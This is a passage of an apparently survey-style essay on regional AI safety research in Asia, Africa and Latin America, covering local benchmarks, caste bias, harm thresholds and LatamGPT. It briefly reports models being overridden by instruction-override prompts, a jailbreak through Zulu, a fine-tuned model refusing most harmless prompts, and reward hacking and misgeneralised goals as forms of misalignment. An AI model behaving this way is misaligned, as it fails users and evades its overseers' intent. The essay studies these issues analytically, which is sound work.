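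The project used a panel of undergraduates to judge machine-written questions, which falls short of a community defining harm for itself. It also uses language as a proxy for culture, so it treats all Arabic speakers as sharing one culture. Its automatic filter kept only questions that a toxicity scorer rated above a threshold, although the 2026 agenda warns that such scores miss cultural harm.

### What a translated test would miss in Taiwan

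*Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin, written by local researchers. Half are harmful. One harmful prompt imitates a delivery notice from the shopping site Shopee. Another is written as a message from the assistant of an "investment teacher" who offers free stock tips on the messaging app LINE. A third warns the family's elders that shrimp and lemon juice together produce arsenic. The harmless prompts closely resemble the harmful ones. One debunks the arsenic rumour, for example, so a model can't pass by reacting to the word "arsenic".

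The team, mostly from the chip company MediaTek, also built Breeze Guard, a model that only classifies prompts as harmful or harmless. They started from Breeze 2, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Traditional Chinese text, and trained it on about 12,000 synthetic examples. People had reviewed many of the examples. The team compared Breeze Guard with IBM's Granite Guardian, a general-purpose safety model of the same size. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts a model catches with the share of prompts it flags that are harmful, and 1 is a perfect score.

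| Category | Granite Guardian | Breeze Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Unlawful financial advice | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Medical misinformation | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Gender discrimination | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Hatred of social groups | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Political manipulation | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Overall | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Nearly all of Granite's errors involve scams and financial advice. It scored perfectly on political abuse, even though Hsu and colleagues had expected foreign models to miss local labels such as "Green Taliban". A likely explanation is that an insult sounds hostile even to someone who doesn't know the slang, whereas a good scam sounds like polite customer service. If so, local knowledge matters most for detecting harmful text that looks ordinary.

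Hsu and colleagues believe that a model needs to pick up this knowledge in its original training, and that later safety training cannot supply it. They didn't test this directly by training Granite on their 12,000 examples. Specialisation also left Breeze Guard weaker on ToxicChat, a set of English prompts from real users, where it scored at best 0.49 and Granite scored 0.65.

### Singlish and the problem of refusing too much

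Singlish, the English creole of Singapore, borrows from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. For *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) turned comments from a popular local forum and from Reddit into prompts and used them to train SEA-Lion, a model for Southeast Asian languages. Most of the team works for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

The team compared several training methods. Direct Preference Optimization, which the Polish group used for European languages, needs a better and a worse answer to each prompt. The team had such pairs only for toxic prompts, where the better answer was always a refusal, so the model could improve its training score by refusing more. It came to refuse 69.4% of harmless prompts. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, so the team could also include ordinary replies to harmless prompts.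 Training the model to imitate good answers and then applying KTO gave the best balance between refusing toxic prompts and answering harmless ones. Refusals of toxic prompts rose from 9.3% to 99.6%, and the model refused 1% of harmless prompts.

Toxic answers fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a cut of about 83%, not the 99% that Lim and colleagues give in their abstract. The remaining 8.7% is odd because the model refused 99.6% of toxic prompts. Most of those answers must have been counted as both refusals and toxic, perhaps because the refusals repeated a slur. The true rate of harmful answers may therefore be lower than the 8.7% in the table.

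The lesson applies well beyond Singapore. Pairs of answers are expensive to collect in a language with few annotators, and a team that collects them only for harmful prompts may produce a model that is safe mainly because it rarely gives useful answers.

### Caste

Most research on bias in language models concerns race and gender rather than caste, the Indian system that ranks people by birth, with Brahmins traditionally at the top and Dalits at the bottom. *Indian-BhED* (Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2023), an early test for caste bias built at Oxford, uses sentences that either repeat or reverse a stereotype. GPT-3.5 and two older models favored the caste stereotype in 63% to 79% of cases.

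A model can also discriminate by leaving people out, even when it doesn't repeat a stereotype. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, and compared the characters with census data. In birth stories from Uttar Pradesh, the more privileged "general" castes' share of characters was 54 percentage points higher than their share of the population. Asking for "another" or "a different" story helped in some states and overcorrected in others. Hindus remained overrepresented in three of the four states whatever the prompt.

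The model wrote about far more inter-caste marriages than take place. Seth and colleagues suggest that it assigned the bride's and groom's castes independently. The chance of a mixed couple would then be the sum of p(1 − p) over the groups, where p is each group's share of the population. With three groups of 30%, 45% and 25%, for example, about 65% of marriages would be mixed. The model's rates were close to the formula's prediction for each state, which suggests that it was swapping labels in a standard story and that its stories reflected little of how caste affects who marries whom.

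GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but newer ones have related problems. In *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026), David Sathuluri tested Grok, Gemini and Claude. When asked who does manual scavenging, the illegal but persistent work of removing human waste by hand, Grok gave a surname associated with Dalit sanitation workers, and none of the models objected to the question. When Sathuluri asked Gemini to polish the email of "a Dalit researcher", it deleted the word "Dalit", while Grok usually kept it. The article does not give the number of trials, so these examples don't establish how often each behavior occurs. Christopher's *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* describes a sociologist whose surname ChatGPT changed to the high-caste "Sharma" while correcting the English in a fellowship application.

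These cases support the claim that toxicity scores miss cultural harm. Neither a story about a Brahmin wedding nor a tidied-up email contains anything toxic. The harm shows up only when someone counts who is missing from the stories, or notices that the edit changed their name.

### Why a local test may not be enough

Better local tests may not help the people most at risk. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), then at Google, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had worked with marginalised communities, mostly in India. They found that several common assumptions about fairness do not hold in India.

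Some common assumptions in AI fairness research may not hold in India. One is that each record in a dataset describes one person, but Indian women often borrow phones, and male heads of household answer surveys on their behalf. Another is that the same clues reveal group membership everywhere. American postcodes can indicate race because of past segregation, but an Indian postcode may contain both a slum and expensive houses, while a surname often reveals caste or religion. Standard fairness measures also draw on American law. "Equal opportunity", for example, requires that qualified people from every group have the same chance of selection. India's constitution provides for reservations, which set aside a share of places for disadvantaged groups, so a system could meet the American standard without meeting the Indian one.

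Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adapting a model to India can become "window dressing" if the people it affects have no power over it. A facial recognition service for police in eight states retrained a Western system on photographs of Indian film stars, who are mostly fair-skinned. Some cities made sanitation workers, many of them Dalits, wear trackers with cameras and microphones. Making these trackers more accurate for Dalits would not make them fairer to Dalits. The study predates ChatGPT, but this objection applies equally to a caste benchmark that a company runs privately and need not act on.

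### What the national institutes test

Governments in the region have taken up parts of this work, Singapore's most actively. In late 2024 its media and technology regulator, IMDA, brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asia-Pacific countries, to look for cultural stereotypes in language models. A single prompt was often enough to produce one, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. Singapore's AI safety institute has also worked with Korea's to test AI agents. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reports that agents leaked sensitive data during routine office tasks even when nobody was attacking them.

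India's institute coordinates universities, companies and ministries. IndiaAI, the government programme behind it, describes its purpose as "indigenous research" relevant to the developing world. The programme chose five safety projects from more than 400 proposals (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts with cutting edge solutions* lists projects on forged signatures and fake video, cloned voices, and gender bias in farming models, along with a tool that probes language models for weaknesses. IIT Kharagpur won support for the work on voices, not for multilingual alignment. Most of the projects deal with fraud and discrimination that Indians already face, and only the probing tool has much in common with the developers' safety frameworks.

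### The joint test in ten languages

Singapore's institute led the largest shared project, with Japan's and Britain's as co-leaders. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated up to 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions.

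Singapore ran the prompts on two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but did not disclose which results belonged to which model. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not, then people who knew the language graded it again, and their grades were the ones used. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of those in English. Attempts to override instructions succeeded most often, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Both models protected privacy less well in English than in some of the other languages.

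The human and machine graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the most common type of disagreement, a model gave a warning and then the harmful information. When asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, one model recommended getting legal advice but also explained what the sample would need. The machine grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it.

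In Japanese, the grading error was larger than the difference in safety that the institutes were trying to measure. A developer who relied only on a machine grader could easily find a false gap or miss a real one. But each institute used few annotators to grade its own languages, so Japan's high figure may partly reflect stricter annotators rather than a less accurate machine grader. The institutes also ran the tests only once for most languages. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on weapons and cyberattacks from an industry group of leading developers, cites the grading gaps in Japanese and Telugu.

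### Can local tests be compared?

If every country builds its own tests, the results may not be comparable. India alone has produced or inspired at least five tests of social bias since 2023: *Indian-BhED*, *IndiBias* (2024), *FairI Tales* (2025), *IndiCASA* (2025) and *DECASTE*. Khandelwal's team measured a preference between sentences, while Seth's counted characters in stories, and a 70% preference can't sensibly be combined with a surplus of 54 percentage points. A company that sells one model in 50 countries may not know which of these numbers to improve first.

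The joint test used the same prompts, models and criteria throughout, which makes its results easier to compare, but translation made them less comparable than they look. Canada's institute translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong, then judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some of the prompts described nothing wrong. One Telugu prompt asked whether a resident of Yokohama was the biological parent of someone called Mika, and the reply digressed into the life of the actress Reese Witherspoon. Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation isn't enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture.

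Many decisions don't require comparing countries. A bank in Taipei that needs to know which of two models catches more Taiwanese scams can use the Taiwan benchmark to find out. For international work, institutes could share a procedure instead of a list of questions. Each language would have the same categories, paired harmless prompts, repeated runs and several human graders. A small translated set could also show roughly where a model is weakest. This would need many more annotators than the joint test had, and the local questions would need regular rewriting because slang and scams change quickly.

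## Africa: severe harm judged by local conditions

Kenya took part in the joint test in which the institutes judged whether a model's answers in ten languages were acceptable. Some African researchers want to revisit an earlier decision about how large a harm has to be before anyone tests for it. A failure that a rich country would absorb could be a catastrophe in a country with few doctors and small financial reserves.

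Two research agendas start from this concern. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Ireri, Abungu and colleagues keep the developers' focus on sudden, large-scale harm but redefine such harm for African countries. Most of these researchers work at the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, or at the University of Cape Town's African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) covers a much wider range of harms, from faked election material to lost jobs. Samuel Segun of the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, wrote it with at least 20 co-authors.

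Jonathan Shock of Cape Town and Stephanie Kasaon worked on both papers, so the groups overlap. The field is also small. The targets on the University of Cape Town's *Impact & Outcomes* page include at least six publications, training for at least 20 researchers from seven or more countries, and influence on policy in at least two African countries.

### A threshold tied to national output

Ireri and colleagues define a severe AI risk as a material risk that a frontier model will lead to "critical harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs a country 5% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces in a year. Their casualty threshold is close to OpenAI's, but their economic threshold, set as a share of GDP, is new. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage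 in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

To justify judging severe harm by local conditions, Ireri and colleagues imagine a disaster that costs $200 billion. Kenya's GDP is about $130 billion, so the loss would be about 150% of its yearly output, and its $10 billion in foreign reserves would cover only 5% of the loss. Britain's GDP is about $3.6 trillion, so the same loss would be about 6% of its yearly output, and Britain could spend $175 billion in reserves and borrow the rest. They expect that Britain would recover fairly quickly, while Kenya would probably need an international bailout lasting decades.

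The example arguably understates their case. A disaster confined to Kenya could hardly cost $200 billion, about 18 months of the country's output. With a threshold in the hundreds of billions, almost no such disaster would count as severe on economic grounds, however badly it damaged the country. A threshold of 5% of GDP would be $6.5 billion for Kenya and about $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa.

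Some of the thresholds that the team criticises have since changed. The figure it attributes to Anthropic, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, comes from the company's 2023 policy. Anthropic's current version gives no figure and uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The collapse of a single African economy might not qualify under that wording.

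New York's law originally set the threshold for severe harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed an amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says New York now uses California's definition, which requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

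OpenAI therefore uses two definitions of severe harm. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with such laws, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The figures in its Preparedness Framework are much higher but may change, since Constantin reported that the company was rewriting that document.

| Source | People killed or seriously injured | Economic loss |
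|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, current policy | No figure | No figure |
| California, and New York as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands | 5% of a country's GDP |

The 5% rule would flag many more economic disasters than OpenAI's own framework. For example, a $7 billion loss in Kenya would count as severe. But the rule's financial threshold is lower than the $1 billion in the state laws only in countries with a GDP below $20 billion, and it is higher in larger economies. A $2 billion loss in Kenya would meet California's financial threshold but not the African one.

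The bigger difference from the state laws is which kinds of failure count. According to Cooley, the laws' definition requires the harm to come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with weapons, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. An AI medical assistant that gave the same wrong advice in a thousand clinics would do none of these things, however many patients died. Ireri and colleagues do not use such a list, so they would count those deaths.

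The 5% rule is easier to use for a single country than for a model released worldwide. Someone designing tests for one country can look up its GDP and use the threshold to decide which scenarios deserve attention, which is mainly what the team has in mind. For a developer that releases one model everywhere, the lowest threshold would in effect apply to every release, and a single large fraud could cost more than São Tomé's $40 million. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and a worldwide threshold of $40 million would defeat that purpose. In rich countries, a literal 5% rule would raise the bar, to about $180 billion in Britain and well over $1 trillion in the United States.

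A developer could avoid both problems by keeping its present thresholds and adding the 5% test for countries where it helps put a model into essential services. In January 2026, for instance, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. The companies and health ministries involved in such a programme know which countries it covers and could work out what a 5% loss would mean in each.

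A failure that cost each of ten neighbouring countries 3% of its GDP would still not count as severe in any of them. Ireri and colleagues scale the threshold for financial losses to the size of a country's economy, but they don't scale the threshold for deaths to its population, although 2,000 deaths would be close to 1% of São Tomé's population. They scale losses because small economies find it harder to recover, and that reasoning seems to apply to deaths as well. But scaling deaths would mean that a Nigerian life counted for less than a life in São Tomé, which few people would accept. They call the exact percentage of GDP debatable and expect to revise it if it misses extreme cases.

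### From a hazard to a disaster

The team uses three terms from disaster research to explain how a severe risk arises. A hazard is the source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that allows it to do harm, and exposure is roughly how many people and systems it can reach.

In a clinic that relies on an AI assistant, the hazard might be the model's tendency to misread symptoms, and the vulnerability is that no one is there to catch the mistake. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal coverage. Only 40% of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity. Exposure grows as more clinics use the same model.

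Suppose the assistant gives bad advice in 1% of a million consultations, or 10,000 times. The bad advice reaches 500 patients if staff catch 95% of the mistakes, but 5,000 if overworked staff catch only half. An evaluator who measured only the model's error rate would report 1% in both cases. Ireri and colleagues call this a problem of portability, because developers and regulators assume that a result from a well-equipped setting will hold elsewhere.

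They compare it to the campaign to eradicate malaria. From 1955 the World Health Organization led a global programme that relied on sustained spraying and barely adapted its methods to local conditions. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where public health systems were too weak to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication. Some areas would have done better with gradual reduction. The organisers had extrapolated from early local successes, although, as one history of the programme put it, "nobody knew how to deal with the problems of tropical Africa". In 2021 malaria was still the fourth most common cause of death in Africa, and was not among the top five on any other continent.

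The comparison is a good warning about extrapolation, but the team goes too far in saying that the hazard was the same everywhere. Tropical Africa has mosquitoes that are unusually good at spreading malaria, so the danger was greater there. The danger from AI may also vary by place. Where safeguards are weaker in the local language, people face a more dangerous model as well as a weaker health system. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, which Abungu co-wrote, mentions that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu.

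A risk must pass two further tests to count as severe. The first is amplification, which means that the harm would reach the threshold only because of frontier AI. This resembles the "but-for" test in law, under which an act counts as a cause of an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. The team uses this strict test so that evaluators concentrate on cases where changing the AI would prevent the disaster.

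Applied strictly, the test would exclude AI failures in some of the places where people are already in most danger. If an epidemic would have killed 600 people and a faulty AI system raises the toll to 2,500, the case counts because the AI pushed the harm over the threshold. If the epidemic would have killed 3,000 people anyway and the faulty system raises the toll to 5,000, the case doesn't count because the harm was already over the threshold, even though the AI caused slightly more deaths than in the first case. Counting only the deaths that AI adds would solve this.

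The second test is suddenness. Ireri and colleagues look at how quickly people died in recent African crises, such as the killing of hundreds of civilians in about a day in the Ethiopian town of Axum in 2020, and the violence after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, which killed at least 3,000 people in five months. Their main threshold is thousands of deaths over months, but they also accept hundreds within weeks. They class a thousand deaths over a decade as a "societal impact" of AI, which they think calls for different methods. Burundi's 2015 political crisis, one of their reference cases, falls between these definitions because it killed an estimated 700 to 1,000 people within a year.

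The team suggests finding risks worth testing by working out how past disasters unfolded and asking where a frontier model could have made each one much worse. The method then depends on local conditions. Where few people are online, researchers should trace indirect routes to harm, such as AI-written incitement spread by radio or text message. If AI specialists are scarce, foreign experts can estimate what models will be able to do, while African health officials and conflict analysts estimate the consequences.

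For countries with weak institutions, they recommend system-theoretic process analysis, an engineering method that treats an accident as a failure of control. An analyst maps how the AI system, its operators, its sensors and its regulators control one another, then asks what happens when one of those controls fails. If an operator needs an internet connection to stop an AI agent, and the connection often fails, human oversight isn't reliable, and the agent should stop safely by itself.

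Basing the scenarios on past disasters makes them realistic, but the team acknowledges that this approach will not reveal entirely new kinds of harm. The paper is a proposal and contains no test results, so it is unclear whether evaluations built this way would find dangerous failures that existing ones miss.

### Does misalignment have an African form?

The dangers described so far come from existing weaknesses that AI makes worse. Ireri and colleagues treat misalignment separately because the danger there comes from the model itself, which pursues something other than what people intended. Although they put much weight on local conditions, they conclude that this problem has no distinctly African version.

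They describe training as optimisation, in which an algorithm adjusts the model until it scores as well as possible on some measure. They say misalignment could come from the optimisation method, the model's design, or the data that determine which outputs count as best.

The mathematics of optimisation is the same everywhere, so a model that has learned to exploit a loophole in its scoring (reward hacking) will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London". African developers also use the same model designs as everyone else. Every design favours some patterns over others, so a model in any country may learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training and differs from it later.

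Data is the difficult part, because values and living conditions do vary. The team answers that every real dataset is a sample from one underlying distribution of human behaviour, since people everywhere share basic needs and abilities. African data is a subset of this distribution and overlaps with Western data in many places. On this view, a model misbehaves in Africa because the situations it is used in differ from those it was trained on, which can happen anywhere. Further training on African data doesn't create a new kind of failure, because it only changes which of the possible behaviours the model ends up with. African conditions may expose hidden failures and make them more harmful, but the kinds of failure are universal.

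The steps about optimisation and model design are hard to dispute, but the step about data is weaker. African behaviour is part of human behaviour, as is every group's, but this is little evidence of how well a model trained on everyone will serve any one group. Training reduces the average error. Suppose African data makes up 1% of the total, and a model gets 40% of it wrong but only 5% of the rest. Its overall error is 5.35%. Halving the African error would lower that only to 5.15%, so training puts very little pressure on the model to improve there.

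People also disagree about what a model should do, and sampling more of them would not remove the disagreement. Suppose 90% of judges prefer answer A to a request and 10% prefer answer B. Under the usual formula for reward models, the best fit scores A about 2.2 points higher than B. Developers then train the language model towards the higher score, so it gives nearly everyone A. The reward model has learned the combined preferences perfectly and the request is no different from those in training, yet the language model is misaligned with the people who wanted B. If those people mostly live in one region, the misalignment there comes from the choice of target, not from a shift between training and use.

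The team's conclusion still holds in a narrower form. Neither problem is peculiar to Africa, since a small minority in Europe could run into both. But problems with the same cause can need different remedies, and the team makes a similar point about malaria. Ireri and colleagues write that solving alignment problems in African contexts would imply solving them for humanity at large. However, a solution developed elsewhere won't necessarily work in Africa. Banerjee's group in India found that corrections made in English often failed to carry over to Hindi. A developer that fixed a universal flaw using English data could likewise leave it in place for Hausa speakers.

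### A wider agenda, and slower harms

Segun and colleagues begin with Africa's distinctive risks, which include election interference with deepfakes, dependence on foreign companies that extract African data, a shortage of computing power, disruption of work, and environmental harm that falls heavily on a continent already exposed to climate change. According to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025), speakers at the paper's launch also discussed how weak cybersecurity and limited data literacy leave people open to harm.

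Altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped to amplify ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, according to a paper by Segun cited in Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026). OpenAI has also documented attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. Neither episode would qualify as severe under the ILINA definition, although Ireri and colleagues worry a good deal about AI-written incitement that leads to mass violence. They would start testing when such material could cause a massacre, whereas Segun already considers election manipulation a safety failure.

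Segun and colleagues propose a plan in five parts:

- policy that puts first the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

They want education to teach people more than how to use AI tools. In its *Submission to the UN call for written input*, the Global Center on AI Governance writes that people need to know enough about AI to assert their rights and hold governments and companies to account. The plan also depends on institutions that can act on what people learn. At a talk described in the University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), Segun warned against copying laws such as the European Union's AI Act without adapting them, because a law that nobody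 enforces can give an illusion of protection. Kenya belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes at the time but had no institute of its own.

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute, separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from a system's capabilities, such as deceiving people or helping someone build a weapon, while deployment risks come from how institutions use the system. For example, a lender's scoring system may shut out informal workers, or an automated welfare system may offer no way to appeal. Because these harms depend on the relationship between a system, an institution and the people affected, a model can pass every frontier safety test and still be unsafe in another country.

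Orembo adds that international safety proposals assume conditions such as working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and a press that can expose failures. Where these conditions hold, a company's transparency report can lead to a lawsuit or an investigation, but elsewhere it may have no effect.

This is close to the ILINA team's account of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, but the two disagree about slow harm. Orembo describes deployment risks as "slow violence" and considers them existential for that reason. Ireri and colleagues exclude slow harm from their definition because they assume people can manage it and recover from it more easily. That assumption is reasonable where somebody keeps records and has the power to intervene. But the team itself describes countries with weak state capacity and scarce data, where a lender could wrongly reject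 people for years without anyone noticing. The team's best argument for leaving such cases out is that evaluations are expensive and the methods for studying a sudden disaster are of little use for studying a decade of bad credit decisions.

Orembo treats language failures as deployment risks, but at least one of them is a flaw in the model. In this example, from the preliminary report of a United Nations scientific panel, machine translation rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A tester who spoke both languages could have found the error before release. Better tests would not, however, fix a welfare system that lacks appeals, because the agency that runs it is at fault and claimants need a change in the law.

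The two agendas largely agree on institutions. Orembo thinks it is unrealistic for each of Africa's 54 countries to build its own testing body, and proposes a regional institute that would work through the African Union and pool scarce experts. Segun's plan includes a very similar institute. Ireri and colleagues also want African governments to pay for local datasets and safety research, and to write evaluation requirements into their laws.

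### What African governments have taken up

African governments have so far shown more interest in using AI than in testing it. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI." Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten governments and the African Union, along with strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the Union. They rated the emphasis on development as high in every strategy. They rated the emphasis on safety as high in Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies, and low in those of Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia.

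Where governments discuss risk, they mostly mention disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, which are closer to Segun's and Orembo's concerns than to the disasters in the ILINA framework. Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of the concentration of power or the dangers of more capable models. In May 2025, Brookings likewise observed that African leaders seemed to have given bias more attention than other risks, and warned that highly capable AI could bring unparalleled manipulation and more damaging armed conflicts.

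The ratings are two readers' judgements of a small set of documents, and official documents from the same country can score differently. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, while its speeches scored low. Official statements are also weak evidence of what a government does when it buys a system.

Iluobe and Selvan find the common explanation for the low priority of safety incomplete. It holds that poor countries treat safety as a luxury, to be dealt with after hospitals and electricity, but they note that disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already problems, and that large technology companies influence what governments regard as urgent. Some African officials have firm ideas about which outcomes to avoid, though these don't always resemble a developer's list of dangerous capabilities. At a roundtable in February 2026, reported in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective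 Action* (2026), the Kenyan ambassador Philip Thigo named systems that make African countries dependent and systems that extract African data while concentrating its value elsewhere.

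## Latin America: joining, building separately or adapting the agenda

Dependence on foreign AI, which Philip Thigo warned about in Kenya, is also a common worry in Latin America. Public debate about AI there mostly concerns bias, jobs, surveillance and control of data, and fewer people work on loss of control. A Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's AI safety work in 2026 described three responses to the US and UK agenda: joining Northern institutions, building separate models and computing capacity, and adapting Northern methods to local problems. The researcher favours adaptation and calls it *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism. Brazilian modernists of the 1920s used the word for digesting foreign influences to make something of their own, instead of copying or refusing them.

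### Joining: the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), founded in 2024, calls itself the largest group of its kind in Latin America. More than 250 people belong to its WhatsApp community, and over 80 have taken its courses. It also started AISAR, a technical research fellowship that took six scholars in late 2025 and planned to take 15 in its second round. BAISH says it has helped five members into full-time AI safety jobs and that 20 have won places on outside fellowships and training programmes.

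The case for joining is that a few companies abroad will build the most dangerous systems, so an Argentine who wants to make those systems safer can probably do most by working with people close to those companies. Joining is also cheap: BAISH recently asked for $27,000, enough to pay one and a half senior staff for six months.

BAISH lists seven works published since June 2025 by people connected to it: three hackathon projects, two preprints, a workshop paper and a master's thesis. Their topics include monitoring a model's written reasoning, making tests of weapons knowledge more robust, and finding loopholes in a proposed moratorium on superintelligence. The hub marks one author of each work as a member, and in six of the seven that member is one of its co-founders, Eitan Sprejer or Luca De Leo.

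One of the preprints, by María Victoria Carro and colleagues, studies debate, a proposed way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. This works only if the truth is easier to defend convincingly than a falsehood. Carro's team found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. That is encouraging if the beliefs are true, but it would help the wrong side win if both debaters shared a false belief.

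None of the seven works is about Spanish or Latin America. If Ireri and colleagues are right that misalignment takes the same form everywhere, this is not a flaw in the research, but it does mean that the hub supplies people to the existing agenda without adding questions to it. The employers the hub names, such as Equistamp and 80,000 Hours, are foreign. Sixteen volunteers run the hub. Its directors say it most lacks senior people and time, and every experienced member who leaves for a job abroad makes that shortage harder to fix.

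Two earlier programmes have closed. Condor Camp ran three camps for Brazilian university students, and the AI Futures Fellowship hosted researchers at a Mexico City university for eight weeks in early 2024. There seems to be no public explanation for either closure. Lack of money isn't an obvious reason for Condor Camp's, since the American funder Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to it totalling about $954,000. Perhaps short programmes without permanent staff or university posts end when their organisers move on.

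### Building: LatamGPT

LatamGPT is the region's best-known attempt to build a model of its own. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads the project, with partners in 15 countries. At the launch in February 2026, President Gabriel Boric contrasted how much information there is about the siege of Calais with how little there is about the siege of Chillán, in Chile's war of independence (Euronews, 2026).

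Tests support this complaint. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) includes results for four models from American, French and Chinese companies. When asked in Spanish, all four scored about 6 to 10 points lower on questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America than on questions about Spain.

CENIA built LatamGPT by continuing to train Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on about 297 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of text about 20 countries, on subjects from food and mythology to medicine. It then trained the model to follow instructions. According to a copy of the model card (the developers' description of the model) on Hugging Face, more than 75 institutions helped with the data. The card lists only Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported languages. Some accounts also describe LatamGPT as a model for Indigenous languages, but supporting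 them was still an aim at the launch.

CENIA released the model in June 2026 without test results. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (Araujo, 2026) compared it with three other instruction-following models, including Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 70B. All the tests were in Spanish, and the scores are percentages.

| Test | LatamGPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
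| CHOCLO (regional culture) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (regional culture) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic reasoning) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

On CHOCLO, LatamGPT beat Llama by 1.9 points. This gain is very unlikely to be chance, since the test has nearly 105,000 questions, but it is small compared with the loss of almost 16 points in academic reasoning. CHOCLO was also made by the LatamGPT project. The 2.6-point lead on Trueque is weak evidence because that test has only 500 questions, and Google's smaller Gemma scored much higher on it. Araujo suspects that the model lost some of its general abilities while learning regional facts, but can't confirm this without the version from before instruction training.

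Nobody seems to have published a safety evaluation of LatamGPT since its release, and Araujo's tests don't cover safety. The model card leaves filters, monitoring and evaluation to whoever puts the model into a product. This matters more than it would for a lightly modified chatbot because CENIA started from Meta's base model, which Meta had not yet trained to refuse requests. LatamGPT's refusals must therefore come mostly from CENIA's own instruction training, which the card says covers instructions, conversation and language tasks, with no mention of refusals.

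The gap may soon have practical consequences. In October 2026, Microsoft and CENIA agreed to develop case studies in education, public services and health (TeleSemana, *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure*, 2026), but LatamGPT's model card warns against using the model in health or education without additional controls.

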